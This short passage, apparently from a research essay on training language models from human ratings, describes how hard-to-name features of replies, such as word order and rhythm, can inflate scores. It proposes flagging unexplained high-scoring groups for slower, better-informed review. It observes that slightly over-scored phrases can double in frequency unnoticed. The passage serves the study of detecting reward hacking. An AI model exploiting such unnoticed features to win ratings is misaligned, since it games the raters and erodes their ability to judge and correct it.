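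The search takes little effort only for features that somebody thinks to look for. An influence might depend on a combination of word order, rhythm and timing that has no name and can't be removed with a simple edit. Researchers could look for groups of high-scoring replies that they can't explain, and send those for slower, better-informed ratings first. Most of the remaining risk would then be in replies that score only slightly too high, since at β = 0.1 even a phrase that wins 52 to 48 can double in frequency without standing out.
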